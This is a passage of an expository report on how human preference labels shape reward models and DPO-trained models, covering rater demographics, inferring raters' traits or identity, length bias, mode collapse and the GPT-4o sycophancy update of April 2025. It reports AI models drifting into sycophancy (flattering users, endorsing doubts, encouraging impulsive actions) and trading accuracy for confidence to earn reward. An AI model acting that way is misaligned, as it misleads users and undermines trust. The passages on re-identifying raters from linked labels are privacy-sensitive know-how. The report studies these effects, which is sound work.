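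Two-way choices are enough when rater identities are known and each rater makes many varied comparisons. But each rater must make more comparisons as the number of features grows, and Chidambaram and colleagues expect a realistic reward model to have a great many features. Their practical method, EM-DPO, looks for a limited number of types of rater. It uses all of a rater's labels to estimate how likely that rater is to belong to each type, then trains a separate model for each type, giving more weight to labels from likely members. It repeats both steps.

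Linked labels make this sorting possible because weak evidence adds up across a rater's choices. Suppose one type of rater picks the longer answer 75% of the time and another, equally common type picks it 25% of the time. If a rater picks the longer answer once, the odds are only 3 to 1 that the rater is of the first type, but if the rater picks it eight times out of ten, the odds are 729 to 1.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on simulated raters. In one experiment, each rater made a single choice according to one of three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites. For the opposites, the trained models predicted preferences with 58.4% accuracy when raters chose among three phrases, and with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy when they chose between two. Training on the raters' true personalities achieved 76.0% and 77.3%, so EM-DPO recovered only part of the difference. For the third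 personality, ordinary DPO, which ignores personalities, did slightly better than either version of EM-DPO.

In another experiment, the researchers used opinion polls from four countries to simulate raters and gave each rater 32 questions. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico, and the differences were at most three percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that real tastes probably vary continuously and that the method's results can depend on its starting point.

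*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also finds that developers need more than anonymous labels. It argues that a single model for different types of people should maximise their average reward, which requires extra information about the raters. It reports that even minimal information brings some improvement, while full feedback from every type allows training to converge on the best model.

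### More than one standard of judgment

When linked labels show persistent disagreement, an observer can infer that more than one standard of judgment produced them. Those standards may not be human, because a mixed panel of LLM judges can imitate this part of the human pattern. Suppose a developer sends 60% of comparisons to an LLM judge that always prefers A and 40% to another that always prefers B. The labels would match those of the divided pool, including the repeats, and a reward model would again score A 0.41 points higher than B.

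Even one language model may apply more than one standard. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several rankings describe such a model's choices better than one. In the study's tests on simulated data, recovery of the separate rankings failed when there were many rankings with highly correlated scores, or when random choices dominated. Similar problems could arise with human raters who share most of their tastes.

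A learner that receives only the combined score cannot distinguish a group of raters who disagree from a single inconsistent rater, let alone human raters from machine raters. For example, people rating a system built only to play a game might disagree about whether it should play cautiously or aggressively, but a reward that favours a mixture of the two could equally come from one programmer who values both.

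## What labels reveal about the people who gave them

Preference labels can reveal information about the pool of raters as a whole, one rater's attributes, such as gender or politics, or that rater's identity. Anonymous labels are enough to study a pool, because only the overall share of each choice matters. To learn much about one person, an observer needs many labels and must know they all came from that person.

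### Who the raters are

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the Community Alignment dataset and compare it with two earlier ones.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
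| Labels linked to raters | No | Yes | Yes |

Most of the labels in HH-RLHF came from only 28 people, so a few individuals' tastes could strongly affect a reward model trained on the dataset. Nobody can check this from the published data, which don't show who gave each label.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* recruited English speakers through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. It recruited 300 people in each of Britain and the United States, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity based on the census. Elsewhere it ran 33 separate national studies, so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not dominate. The raters were born in 75 countries but are still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

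Community Alignment's raters live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang and colleagues hired them through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. Subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity cover 2,215 of the 3,603 raters.

### How preferences differ by country

The ranking of PRISM's 21 language models varied with where the raters came from. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of the regional differences may be chance, because these are the largest movements among many models and regions, and random samples of 100 raters also produced very different rankings.

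Raters from different groups also started conversations about different topics. Americans asked about abortion more often than raters in any other region, older people asked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary people asked more about gender than men did. Of the links between topic and identity that the researchers tested, 11% were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Someone who reads raters' prompts may therefore learn things about them that their choices between answers would not show.

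Zhang and colleagues looked for national differences more directly by surveying 15,000 people from the same five countries as Community Alignment's raters. They used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice, and chose among four answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from a Llama model, and the other three were prepared in advance. Two of the prepared answers leaned towards opposite ends of a scale, and the third was balanced.

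Preferences varied widely within each country. Most people's average choices were near the middle of both scales, but many people favoured each of the four combinations of values. The two scales did not explain significant differences between countries. These preferences would therefore reveal little about a rater's nationality, at least for everyday requests. The language of the conversation would be a far better clue, since someone who chats in Hindi is much more likely to be from India than from Brazil.

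To estimate a pool's make-up from anonymous labels, an observer also has to know how different groups choose. Suppose people with some trait pick the longer answer 55% of the time and people without it 45% of the time. A pool split evenly between the two groups would pick the longer answer 50% of the time, and a pool in which 60% have the trait would pick it 51% of the time. It takes about 23,000 labels to reach odds of 100 to 1 between these two pools. Large datasets contain that many, but a learner with no data about people cannot find out the 55% and 45% rates.

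Even a large set of labels may contain no trace of the raters' values. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing PRISM's raters with an LLM judge that always tried to pick the answer closest to one chosen value, such as tradition. They trained models on the judge's choices and checked whether the models' answers moved towards that value. With PRISM's original answers, the trained models beat their untrained versions only about as often as chance, because nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. When the judge chose from a deliberately varied set of answers that one model wrote to the same prompts, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of the time. Very traditional raters could therefore leave almost no sign of their traditionalism in an ordinary preference dataset.

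### Whose opinions trained models reproduce

Before PRISM and Community Alignment existed, researchers had looked for rater pools in the opinions of finished models, which requires no labels at all. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer and compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with N ordered answers, their score was

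alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1),

where the distance is the average number of steps by which answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of responses into the other. Identical distributions score 1.

Models tuned on human feedback moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, but only relative to other groups. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 for how well it matched the views of very conservative Americans and 0.774 for liberals. The feedback-tuned text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well, scoring 0.661 and 0.721, but the drop was much smaller for liberals.

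Part of this drop probably comes from the model putting nearly all its probability on one answer. It gave over 99% to approval of Joe Biden, and no large group of people is that unanimous. If half of a group strongly approves of something and the other half strongly disapproves, a model that always answers "strongly approve" on a four-point scale scores 0.5, even though its answer exactly matches half the group's.

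Santurkar and colleagues compared finished models and had no labels from the people who trained them, so their study doesn't show that the raters caused the shift towards liberal views. A company's instructions to raters or its choice of example answers could have had the same effect. The pattern also varied by subject, with generally liberal models giving more conservative answers about religion.

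Ryan, Held and Yang looked beyond the United States in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024). They compared models before and after preference training and found that the training created disparities between English dialects and between opinions from different countries, while improving performance in several languages. The before-and-after comparison is better evidence that the training had an effect, but the raters' own dialects are only one possible reason. The texts the raters compared may have contained more of one dialect than another.

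Later models show a similar lean in their values. Zhang and colleagues used an LLM judge to assess open-ended answers from 21 recent models, because models' survey answers often don't match the opinions in their ordinary answers. The English answers almost all favoured secular and self-expression values, while only 41% of the people surveyed had preferences in the same range. If the models had copied a representative pool of people, their answers should have been more varied and closer to the middle. Their shared lean must therefore come from something else, which could be unrepresentative raters, written policies or the text the models were trained on before any rater was involved.

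### "Delve" and regional English

A popular theory holds that chatbots' vocabulary shows where their raters live. ChatGPT became known for overusing "delve", and in 2024 the Guardian journalist Alex Hern pointed out that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. Since technology companies outsource some rating work to Africa, he suggested that the raters' English had influenced the chatbot's word choice.

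Juzek and Ward tested parts of this explanation in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2025). They identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", whose growing use in scientific abstracts probably comes from language models. They found no evidence that the models' architecture, algorithms or training data explained the overuse. Comparisons between models were consistent with a role for human feedback. In an exploratory experiment, however, participants seemed to react to "delve" differently from the other words, so the experiment gave less support to the explanation for that word.

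The follow-up *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) imitated the rating process with words that a Llama model overuses. For certain words, participants systematically preferred the versions of a text that contained them. Human feedback can therefore plausibly make a model overuse words, but this doesn't show that participants made their choices because of their regional English. People in many places may think a formal word makes a text sound more expert.

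To test the regional theory, researchers would need labels on pairs of answers that differ only in the word, along with each rater's variety of English. They would also need to know where a company's raters live, which developers rarely publish.

### Predicting labels from traits

How much labels reveal about a person depends partly on how strongly that person's traits affect them. Most research on this effect concerns offensive language. Several of the studies use the same large collection of online comments, in which five people rated each comment and each person rated about 20. The collection also includes the raters' demographics and their answers to questions about their internet use.

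Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, predicted how offensive a particular person would find a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. A model given only the comment was off by 0.88 points on average. Adding either the rater's demographics or survey answers reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69.

In the PluriHarms dataset, Li and colleagues found that people who had seen more toxic content online, or who used social media more, tended to rate prompts as more harmful. Men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ratings. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not significantly predict ratings by themselves, though they could matter in combination with other traits. Traits were much worse at predicting how consistent a rater was. In the same dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues could rule out moderate or large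 effects on consistency, but not small ones.

Demographics become less useful once a model has been trained on a person's own labels. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. All raters shared the model's early layers, but each had a separate final layer trained on that person's labels. The researchers then added layers for groups of raters, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, and compared these with a control in which they assigned raters to groups at random.

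The real groups did not significantly improve predictions over either the original model or the random groups. For women's labels, the three versions scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 on a 100-point measure of accuracy, with the random groups scoring highest. Groups may still differ on average, but Orlikowski and colleagues named their paper after the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. A person's own labels may already reflect any effect of age or education on their judgment, along with many things that demographics leave out.

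Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, found something similar on the same collection of comments. Their best model was off by 0.75 points with the comment alone, 0.71 with the rater's demographics added, and 0.66 with the rater's other ratings added instead. Adding demographics to a rater's history increased the error for all four models they tried, although they write that it improves predictions. Demographics did help when the models also had the survey answers.

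### Predicting traits from labels

These results don't establish how well an observer could infer raters' traits from their labels. Jaggi and colleagues also tried to predict demographics, but the accuracies they report are for predictions from raters' survey answers, not their ratings. The table compares these accuracies with the one they report for always guessing the most common answer.

| Trait | From survey answers | Most common answer |
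|---|---|---|
| Race | 47% | 9% |
| Gender | 63% | 52% |
| Education | 57% | 52% |
| Political stance | 48% | 40% |
| Importance of religion | 37% | 31% |
| LGBT status | 38% | 81% |

The apparently impressive result for race depends on the 9% figure, which is almost certainly a mistake. If the largest racial group made up only 9% of raters, the pool would need at least 11 groups of nearly equal size, which is implausible for Americans. The largest group's true share could easily be above 47%, in which case the survey answers did not help predict race. Predictions of LGBT status were far less accurate than always guessing the majority. Gender was the clearest success, with smaller gains for education, politics and religion. Adding the text of the comments lowered accuracy for every trait.

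In an appendix, Jaggi and colleagues describe learning an embedding for each rater from that person's ratings. They could not separate demographic groups with straight boundaries between the embeddings. The check was informal and used about 20 ratings per person.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, had more success with 1,481 people who each judged the sentiment of about 41 texts. They assigned each possible label a list of numbers and averaged these lists over all the labels a person gave, so the result depended only on how often the person used each label. The raters fell into five clusters, and the most typical demographics differed between clusters. However, the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye and did not test how accurately a cluster predicts a person's age or background.

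Both methods require labels linked to raters. On the sentiment data, Deng and colleagues raised prediction accuracy from 47% to 65% by adding what the model had learned about each rater. For people whose labels the model had never seen, the same additions lowered accuracy from 44% to 38%.

A simple calculation shows how much an observer might learn from linked preference labels. Take the trait from the earlier example, which raises the chance of choosing the longer answer from 45% to 55%. Each choice of a longer answer multiplies the odds that the rater has the trait by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each choice of a shorter one divides them by the same amount. If the rater does have the trait, the log-likelihood ratio grows on average by

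0.55 × ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ 0.020 per label.

An observer who starts at even odds would expect the median Community Alignment rater's 67 labels to add a total of 1.34 to the natural log of the odds, bringing the odds to about 4 to 1. The median PRISM rater's 19 labels would bring them to only about 1.5 to 1, and reaching 100 to 1 would take about 230 labels.

Individual raters would differ a lot from these averages. With 67 labels, about one in five people who have the trait would by chance choose the shorter answer more often, and the observer would conclude that they lacked it. Rare traits are even harder to identify. If only 19% of raters have the trait, evidence favoring it by 4 to 1 raises the probability that a particular rater has it to just under 50%.

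The calculation also assumes that every comparison bears on the trait and that choices are independent. The responses in a real comparison often differ in ways unrelated to the trait, and several comparisons from one conversation may concern the same topic. But an observer could need fewer labels by combining several kinds of choice or looking for stronger effects. If the trait moved the choice from 40% to 60%, about 57 labels would be enough to reach 100 to 1.

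### Recognising an individual rater

People can be recognisable from their responses even if nobody can infer their demographics. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), four people labelled pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label in writing. The researchers trained a classifier on the responses to 250 pairs and tested whether it could identify which of the four had written the responses to another 250.

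A classifier that used features of the writing, such as its length and use of words like "might", correctly identified which of four people had given a label and explanation 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A classifier that used an embedding of the sentences, label and explanation together reached only 42%, because people who discuss the same sentences write about similar things. Chen and colleagues therefore embedded the label and explanation separately from the sentences, then removed the part that pointed in the same direction as the sentences' embedding, which raised accuracy to about 57%.

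Accuracy improved much more when the researchers averaged many responses from one person, because averaging evens out differences in subject matter while preserving the person's habits. With 50 responses in each average, the classifier was right 96.4% of the time. The researchers drew the test groups repeatedly from the same 250 items, so the groups overlapped and the figure rests on less independent evidence than it seems to. An observer would need to know that all 50 responses came from one person and have earlier responses from each candidate for comparison.

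An observer would learn much less from preference labels alone. The four people did use the labels differently, as one chose "contradiction" most often and another "neutral", but most of the features that differed were writing habits. Community Alignment includes written explanations for 44% of its comparisons, so its raters may be easier to recognise than people who only click on an answer.

Identifying a rater also takes more labels when there are more candidates. With 3,603 candidates, the odds against any particular one start at 3,602 to 1. If, on each label, the rater had a 55% chance of choosing an option that the others had a 45% chance of choosing, an observer would need about 410 labels just to bring the odds to even, six times as many as the median Community Alignment rater gave.

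Removing rater IDs does not always prevent this kind of linking. The comment dataset that Fleisig and colleagues used had no IDs, but each label came with the rater's demographics and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one rater, so the researchers could use the answers as IDs. PRISM's profiles are more detailed, and include each person's country of birth and a short description of their values in their own words. Its creators replaced names with pseudonymous IDs, checked for personal information and forbade users to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that privacy risks remain.

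A learner can also pick up one person's habits if developers train it on that person's records. Chen and colleagues trained separate versions of two small language models to imitate each of the four raters. They rewarded each version for preferring its own rater's label and explanation to another rater's response to the same sentences. This made the intended rater easier to recognise than ordinary fine-tuning did. The method again required rater IDs, and it started with models that could already write fluent English.

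For a domain-restricted system, the form of the feedback may reveal more about raters than its subject does. Marking one proof as better than another records only a choice, but a written paragraph about why a proof is hard to follow also contains a sample of the rater's prose. If developers trained a mathematics system on such comments, it might learn to tell its raters apart by their writing, even though it could not connect the differences with age, gender or nationality.

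## Which traces survive training

A fingerprint in the labels can affect the learner only if training passes it on. Developers have three main ways to train a learner on human judgments: they can train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning, adjust the learner directly on labelled pairs, or have people reward the learner while it acts. The table shows what usually happens to each trace.

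| Trace | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Direct optimization on pairs | Live human reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave each judgment | Removed | Removed, unless the prompts give it away | Kept as one trainer's habits, without a name |
| Order, fatigue and delay | Removed, apart from effects on average choices | Removed by shuffling | Kept |
| Random errors | Blurred into smaller score gaps | Each error reaches the learner, but most blur together | Kept |
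| Disagreement | Blurred into smaller score gaps | Both sides reach the learner, with no link to a rater | Kept if several people give rewards |
| Tastes that raters share | Kept, and often enlarged | Kept, and often enlarged | Kept |

### Averaging in a reward model

A reward model normally trains on labels without names or times, so a rater's identity or tiredness can affect it only by changing the average choice. Random errors and opposing preferences both shrink the gaps between scores. For example, if raters choose at random on 10% of comparisons, a two-point gap shrinks to 1.68 points. The model cannot distinguish this from a pair of answers closer in quality.

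Once trained, a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so the learner never encounters a rater's inconsistency. Some developers keep updating the reward model while the learner trains, as Christiano and colleagues did with Atari games. A change in the raters between updates can then change the learner's reward.

Averaging across raters does not remove a taste that most of them share, and collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of it. The same is true of a temporary taste that many raters share, such as the liking for comforting answers that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect in distressed raters.

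### Direct optimization on pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) treats the learner's own probabilities as scores. Write p₀(A) for the probability that the starting model gives to answer A, p(A) for the learner's probability, and β for the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model (τ in earlier formulas). In this notation, the ideal learner described earlier satisfies

p(A) = p₀(A) × exp(r(A)/β) / Z,

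where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, rearranging this equation recovers the reward from the learner:

r(A) = β × log(p(A)/p₀(A)) + β × log Z.

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss for one label:

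loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−m))),

m = β × log(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − β × log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)).

Before training, m is zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, m rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

Each label pushes the learner towards one answer and away from the other. If 60% of raters prefer A, the conflicting labels balance when m is 0.41, the same lead that a reward model would learn. If a pair has only one label, there is no conflicting label to balance it, and the loss keeps falling as m grows. With enough training, a single mistaken label could therefore strongly affect the learner's behaviour on that pair.

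The learner still has no list of labels to inspect. Developers usually shuffle the data, which breaks up sessions, and leave out the raters' names. But some information about raters can still reach the learner through the prompts. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so training on those conversations exposes the learner to the raters' writing, whichever method the developer uses.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO but leaves open how well the method generalises beyond its training data compared with using an explicit reward model. It is therefore hard to predict which approach would apply a rater's taste more widely to new prompts.

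### Live reward

When people reward a learner as it acts, the learner receives their delays, silences and changing standards in the order they occurred. If one person does all the training, that person's habits are not mixed with anyone else's.

Live reward offers a learner the most information about its trainer, but the learner's algorithm may discard much of it. For example, an algorithm that keeps only the average reward for each action loses the order of the rewards, and with it any sign of the trainer's fatigue.

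### How a small shared taste grows

Suppose a feature adds nothing to an answer's quality, but raters choose the answer that has it a fraction w of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives the feature a lead of log(w/(1 − w)). The ideal learner then multiplies the starting odds of using the feature by

(w/(1 − w))^(1/β).

If β is 1 and the starting model uses the feature half the time, the trained learner uses it as often as raters chose it. A smaller β amplifies the raters' preference. A 56% preference, about the most that Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature, corresponds to odds of 1.27 to 1. If β is 0.1, training raises these odds to the tenth power, about 11 to 1, so the learner uses the feature 92% of the time.

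The same arithmetic can nearly erase a minority's preference. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and the starting model produces both equally often, the ideal learner chooses A over B 98% of the time. DPO has the same ideal solution, so skipping the reward model does not avoid the problem.

Real training may stop well short of the ideal, and the amount of exaggeration also depends on the scale of the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by it. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different learners. To infer the strength of the raters' taste from the strength of a habit in the trained learner, one must know both β and the scale.

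*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves more generally that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(reward/β) among the starting model's answers. When training is weak, comparing average rewards is enough. If answers that endorse a user's false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it, endorsement becomes more common.

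Stronger training gives more weight to rare answers with very high scores. Suppose half of the starting model's answers correct the user, and all of these score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 99% of these score 0 while 1% score 5. The agreeing answers have the lower average score, and training at β = 1 reduces their share slightly, from 50% to 48%. At β = 0.5, where training is stronger, their share rises to 97%, almost entirely because of the few that score 5.

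A confident starting model limits the effect of a trace. If it agrees with a false claim in only 0.1% of its answers, raising the odds of agreement by a factor of 11 brings the rate to 1.1%. A trace can also grow without further training when a developer draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If half of all answers have a feature and the reward model always scores those above the rest, the highest-scoring of four answers has the feature 94% of the time.

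In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this bias caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they considered. They call a systematic tilt in a learned reward "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". A tilt in a proof checker's reward instead suggests that the checker is badly specified. A learner that receives only the reward would have to know whether it was learned from feedback or produced by a checker before it could interpret the tilt this way.

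### A taste for typical text

Language models often produce a narrower range of answers after preference training, which researchers call mode collapse. A model asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee may tell the same one every time. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this to raters' preference for familiar text, citing psychological evidence that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to judge text as more truthful when it is easy to read.

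They measure how typical an answer is by its log-probability under the starting model, and assume that the reward has the form

r(A) = true quality of A + α × log p₀(A),

where α is the strength of the taste. (They also include a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels.) Substituting this into the formula for the ideal learner gives

p(A) ∝ p₀(A) × exp(quality/β) × exp((α/β) × log p₀(A)).

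The last factor equals p₀(A) raised to the power α/β, so

p(A) ∝ p₀(A)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β).

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6. A 2-to-1 probability ratio between two equally good answers in the starting model becomes 64 to 1 in the learner. If the starting model produces three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the learner produces them about 95%, 4% and 0.4% of the time.

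To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair answering the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both base models. Being one standard deviation more typical than the other answer multiplied an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47.

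Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality, since one may be clearer. Some of the raters' estimated preference for typical text may therefore be a preference for good writing.

The estimates also cannot be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 on the average is only 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, which turns a 2-to-1 ratio into 2.1 to 1. Large differences in typicality could still have a large effect. If an advantage of one standard deviation in typicality multiplies the odds in the labels by 1.42, the ideal learner at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by 33.

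Typicality is also a poor fingerprint of human raters. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets and checked how often five base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the other. The rate was 52% to 56% for summaries that people had compared and 56% to 61% for a newer version of HelpSteer. It was similar, at 58% to 60%, for UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4.

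Mode collapse has other causes. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that training on example answers alone also made models' stories less varied, and that more examples reduced the variety further. They attribute this to the limited variety of the examples. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four models on people's answers to social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models repeated themselves more than the survey respondents did, but with enough data all four came close to the respondents' level of variety. The two results are compatible because both sets of models moved towards the variety of their training data. A narrow range of answers is therefore weak evidence that people rated the model.

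Trained models can still produce some of the lost variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, their creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with ordinary requests.

The formula for typicality would also apply to games or proofs if raters preferred outputs to which the starting model gave high probability. A model of human text has learned what people usually write, so its probabilities partly measure what raters find familiar. The probabilities of a game-playing system that started from random play would not reflect what its raters find familiar, so α could be close to zero.

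### Length, then and now

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced a preference for longer answers through each stage of training. They used three datasets: WebGPT, in which people compared long answers to questions; Stack, which turns upvotes on technical answers into preferences; and RLCD, in which a language model was instructed to write both the better and the worse answers. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then a learner.

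To separate length from other improvements, "A Long Way to Go" grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured the rise in reward within each band. On WebGPT, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens during training, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from improvement within bands. That share was 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit before training. The WebGPT estimate is fragile because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, the WebGPT share was 15%.

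Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated raters preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained the ordinary way. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The simulated raters were language models and may have favoured long answers, so the similar results do not show that people would have found the two trained models equally good.

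The reward model exaggerated the raters' preference for longer answers before reinforcement learning began. WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. Most labels were hard for the reward model to learn, and those it predicted confidently tended to follow length. Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation on WebGPT, but the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the same balancing lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62. RLCD contains no human preference labels, so we can't conclude from a trained model's long answers alone that people supplied its reward.

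Newer reward models' scores still correlate with length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of 0.37 for a model from the research institute AllenAI and 0.27 for one from Skywork. These figures aren't directly comparable with Singhal and colleagues' 0.72 because they come from a different test. Correcting for length slightly changed the Skywork model's correlation but raised the AllenAI model's to 0.44. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also tries to correct for a preference for multiple paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text.

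Suppressing one preference can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted points for every token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty pushed the model towards confidence as another way to earn reward. Part of the increase in confidence could also come directly from the penalty, since dropping qualifications is an easy way to shorten an answer.

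They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the tester knows each answer's true value. So a developer has to examine what the learner produces after training. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting bias and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift.

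### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Raters' shared preference for agreement appears to have affected GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

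OpenAI collected the ratings and used them in training before releasing the update. The model therefore did not change with each click, unlike in the robot and game experiments, where reward was live. The company initially assessed that several changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It did not report the effect of each change separately, and said only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

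The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Such trials partly measure thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, and a model that had learned to please users would probably score highly on these measures. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

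Thumbs-up ratings may be especially prone to this bias because the person giving the rating is often the person the model has just agreed with. A hired rater comparing answers to someone else's question has less reason to feel flattered. In its earlier account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

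## Telling human judgments from machine judgments

People and LLM judges share many tastes, though often at different strengths, so a program that tries to tell them apart has to combine many weak clues. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) built one in *Who's Your Judge?*, the most direct test of this approach. Their detector receives a group of judgments, made either by people or by a language model, along with the material being judged. It doesn't see written comments, so it can't rely on the judge's prose.

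### Four datasets and a detector

Li and colleagues started from four collections of human judgments and had 20 language models make judgments of the same kinds.

| Dataset | What the judges did | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Rated an answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity | 0 to 4 for each |
| HelpSteer3 | Compared two answers | −3 to 3 |
| NeurIPS reviews | Rated papers submitted to an AI conference on four qualities, plus their own confidence | Up to 10 points |
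| ANTIQUE | Ranked passages by how well they answered a question | 1 to 4 for each |

HelpSteer3 is the closest of the four to ordinary preference labels.

The detector uses the judges' scores and two kinds of information about the text they judged. The first is measurements such as length, range of vocabulary, sentence structure and use of hedging words like "possibly". The second is scores from a small language model, Qwen-3-8B, which rates the text on its style, wording and format, and on most of the qualities that the judges rated. The detector can therefore learn, for example, that a high score for a long but mediocre answer is more typical of a machine judge.

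A standard classifier made of many decision trees then learns from at least 62,000 judgments per dataset, each marked as human or machine. For each new judgment, it estimates the log-odds that a machine made it, and the detector adds these estimates over the group. If the odds of a machine are 1.5 to 1 for each of four judgments, the sum is 1.62, or odds of about 5 to 1. This sum is a log-likelihood ratio if the classifier's estimates are accurate, the judgments are independent, and human and machine examples were equally common in training.

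### How well it worked

The main results are F1 scores for groups of four judgments. F1 combines the share of machine-judged groups that the detector flags with the share of flagged groups that are machine-judged. The ranges cover three versions of the detector and four ways of prompting a language model to do the same task. RoBERTa is a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on the judges' scores without the text.

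| Dataset | Detector | RoBERTa | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 99.5–99.8% | 98.1% | 49.8–58.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 68.1–74.0% | 50.9% | 48.8–50.3% |
| NeurIPS reviews | 97.0–98.7% | 96.2% | 43.9–51.2% |
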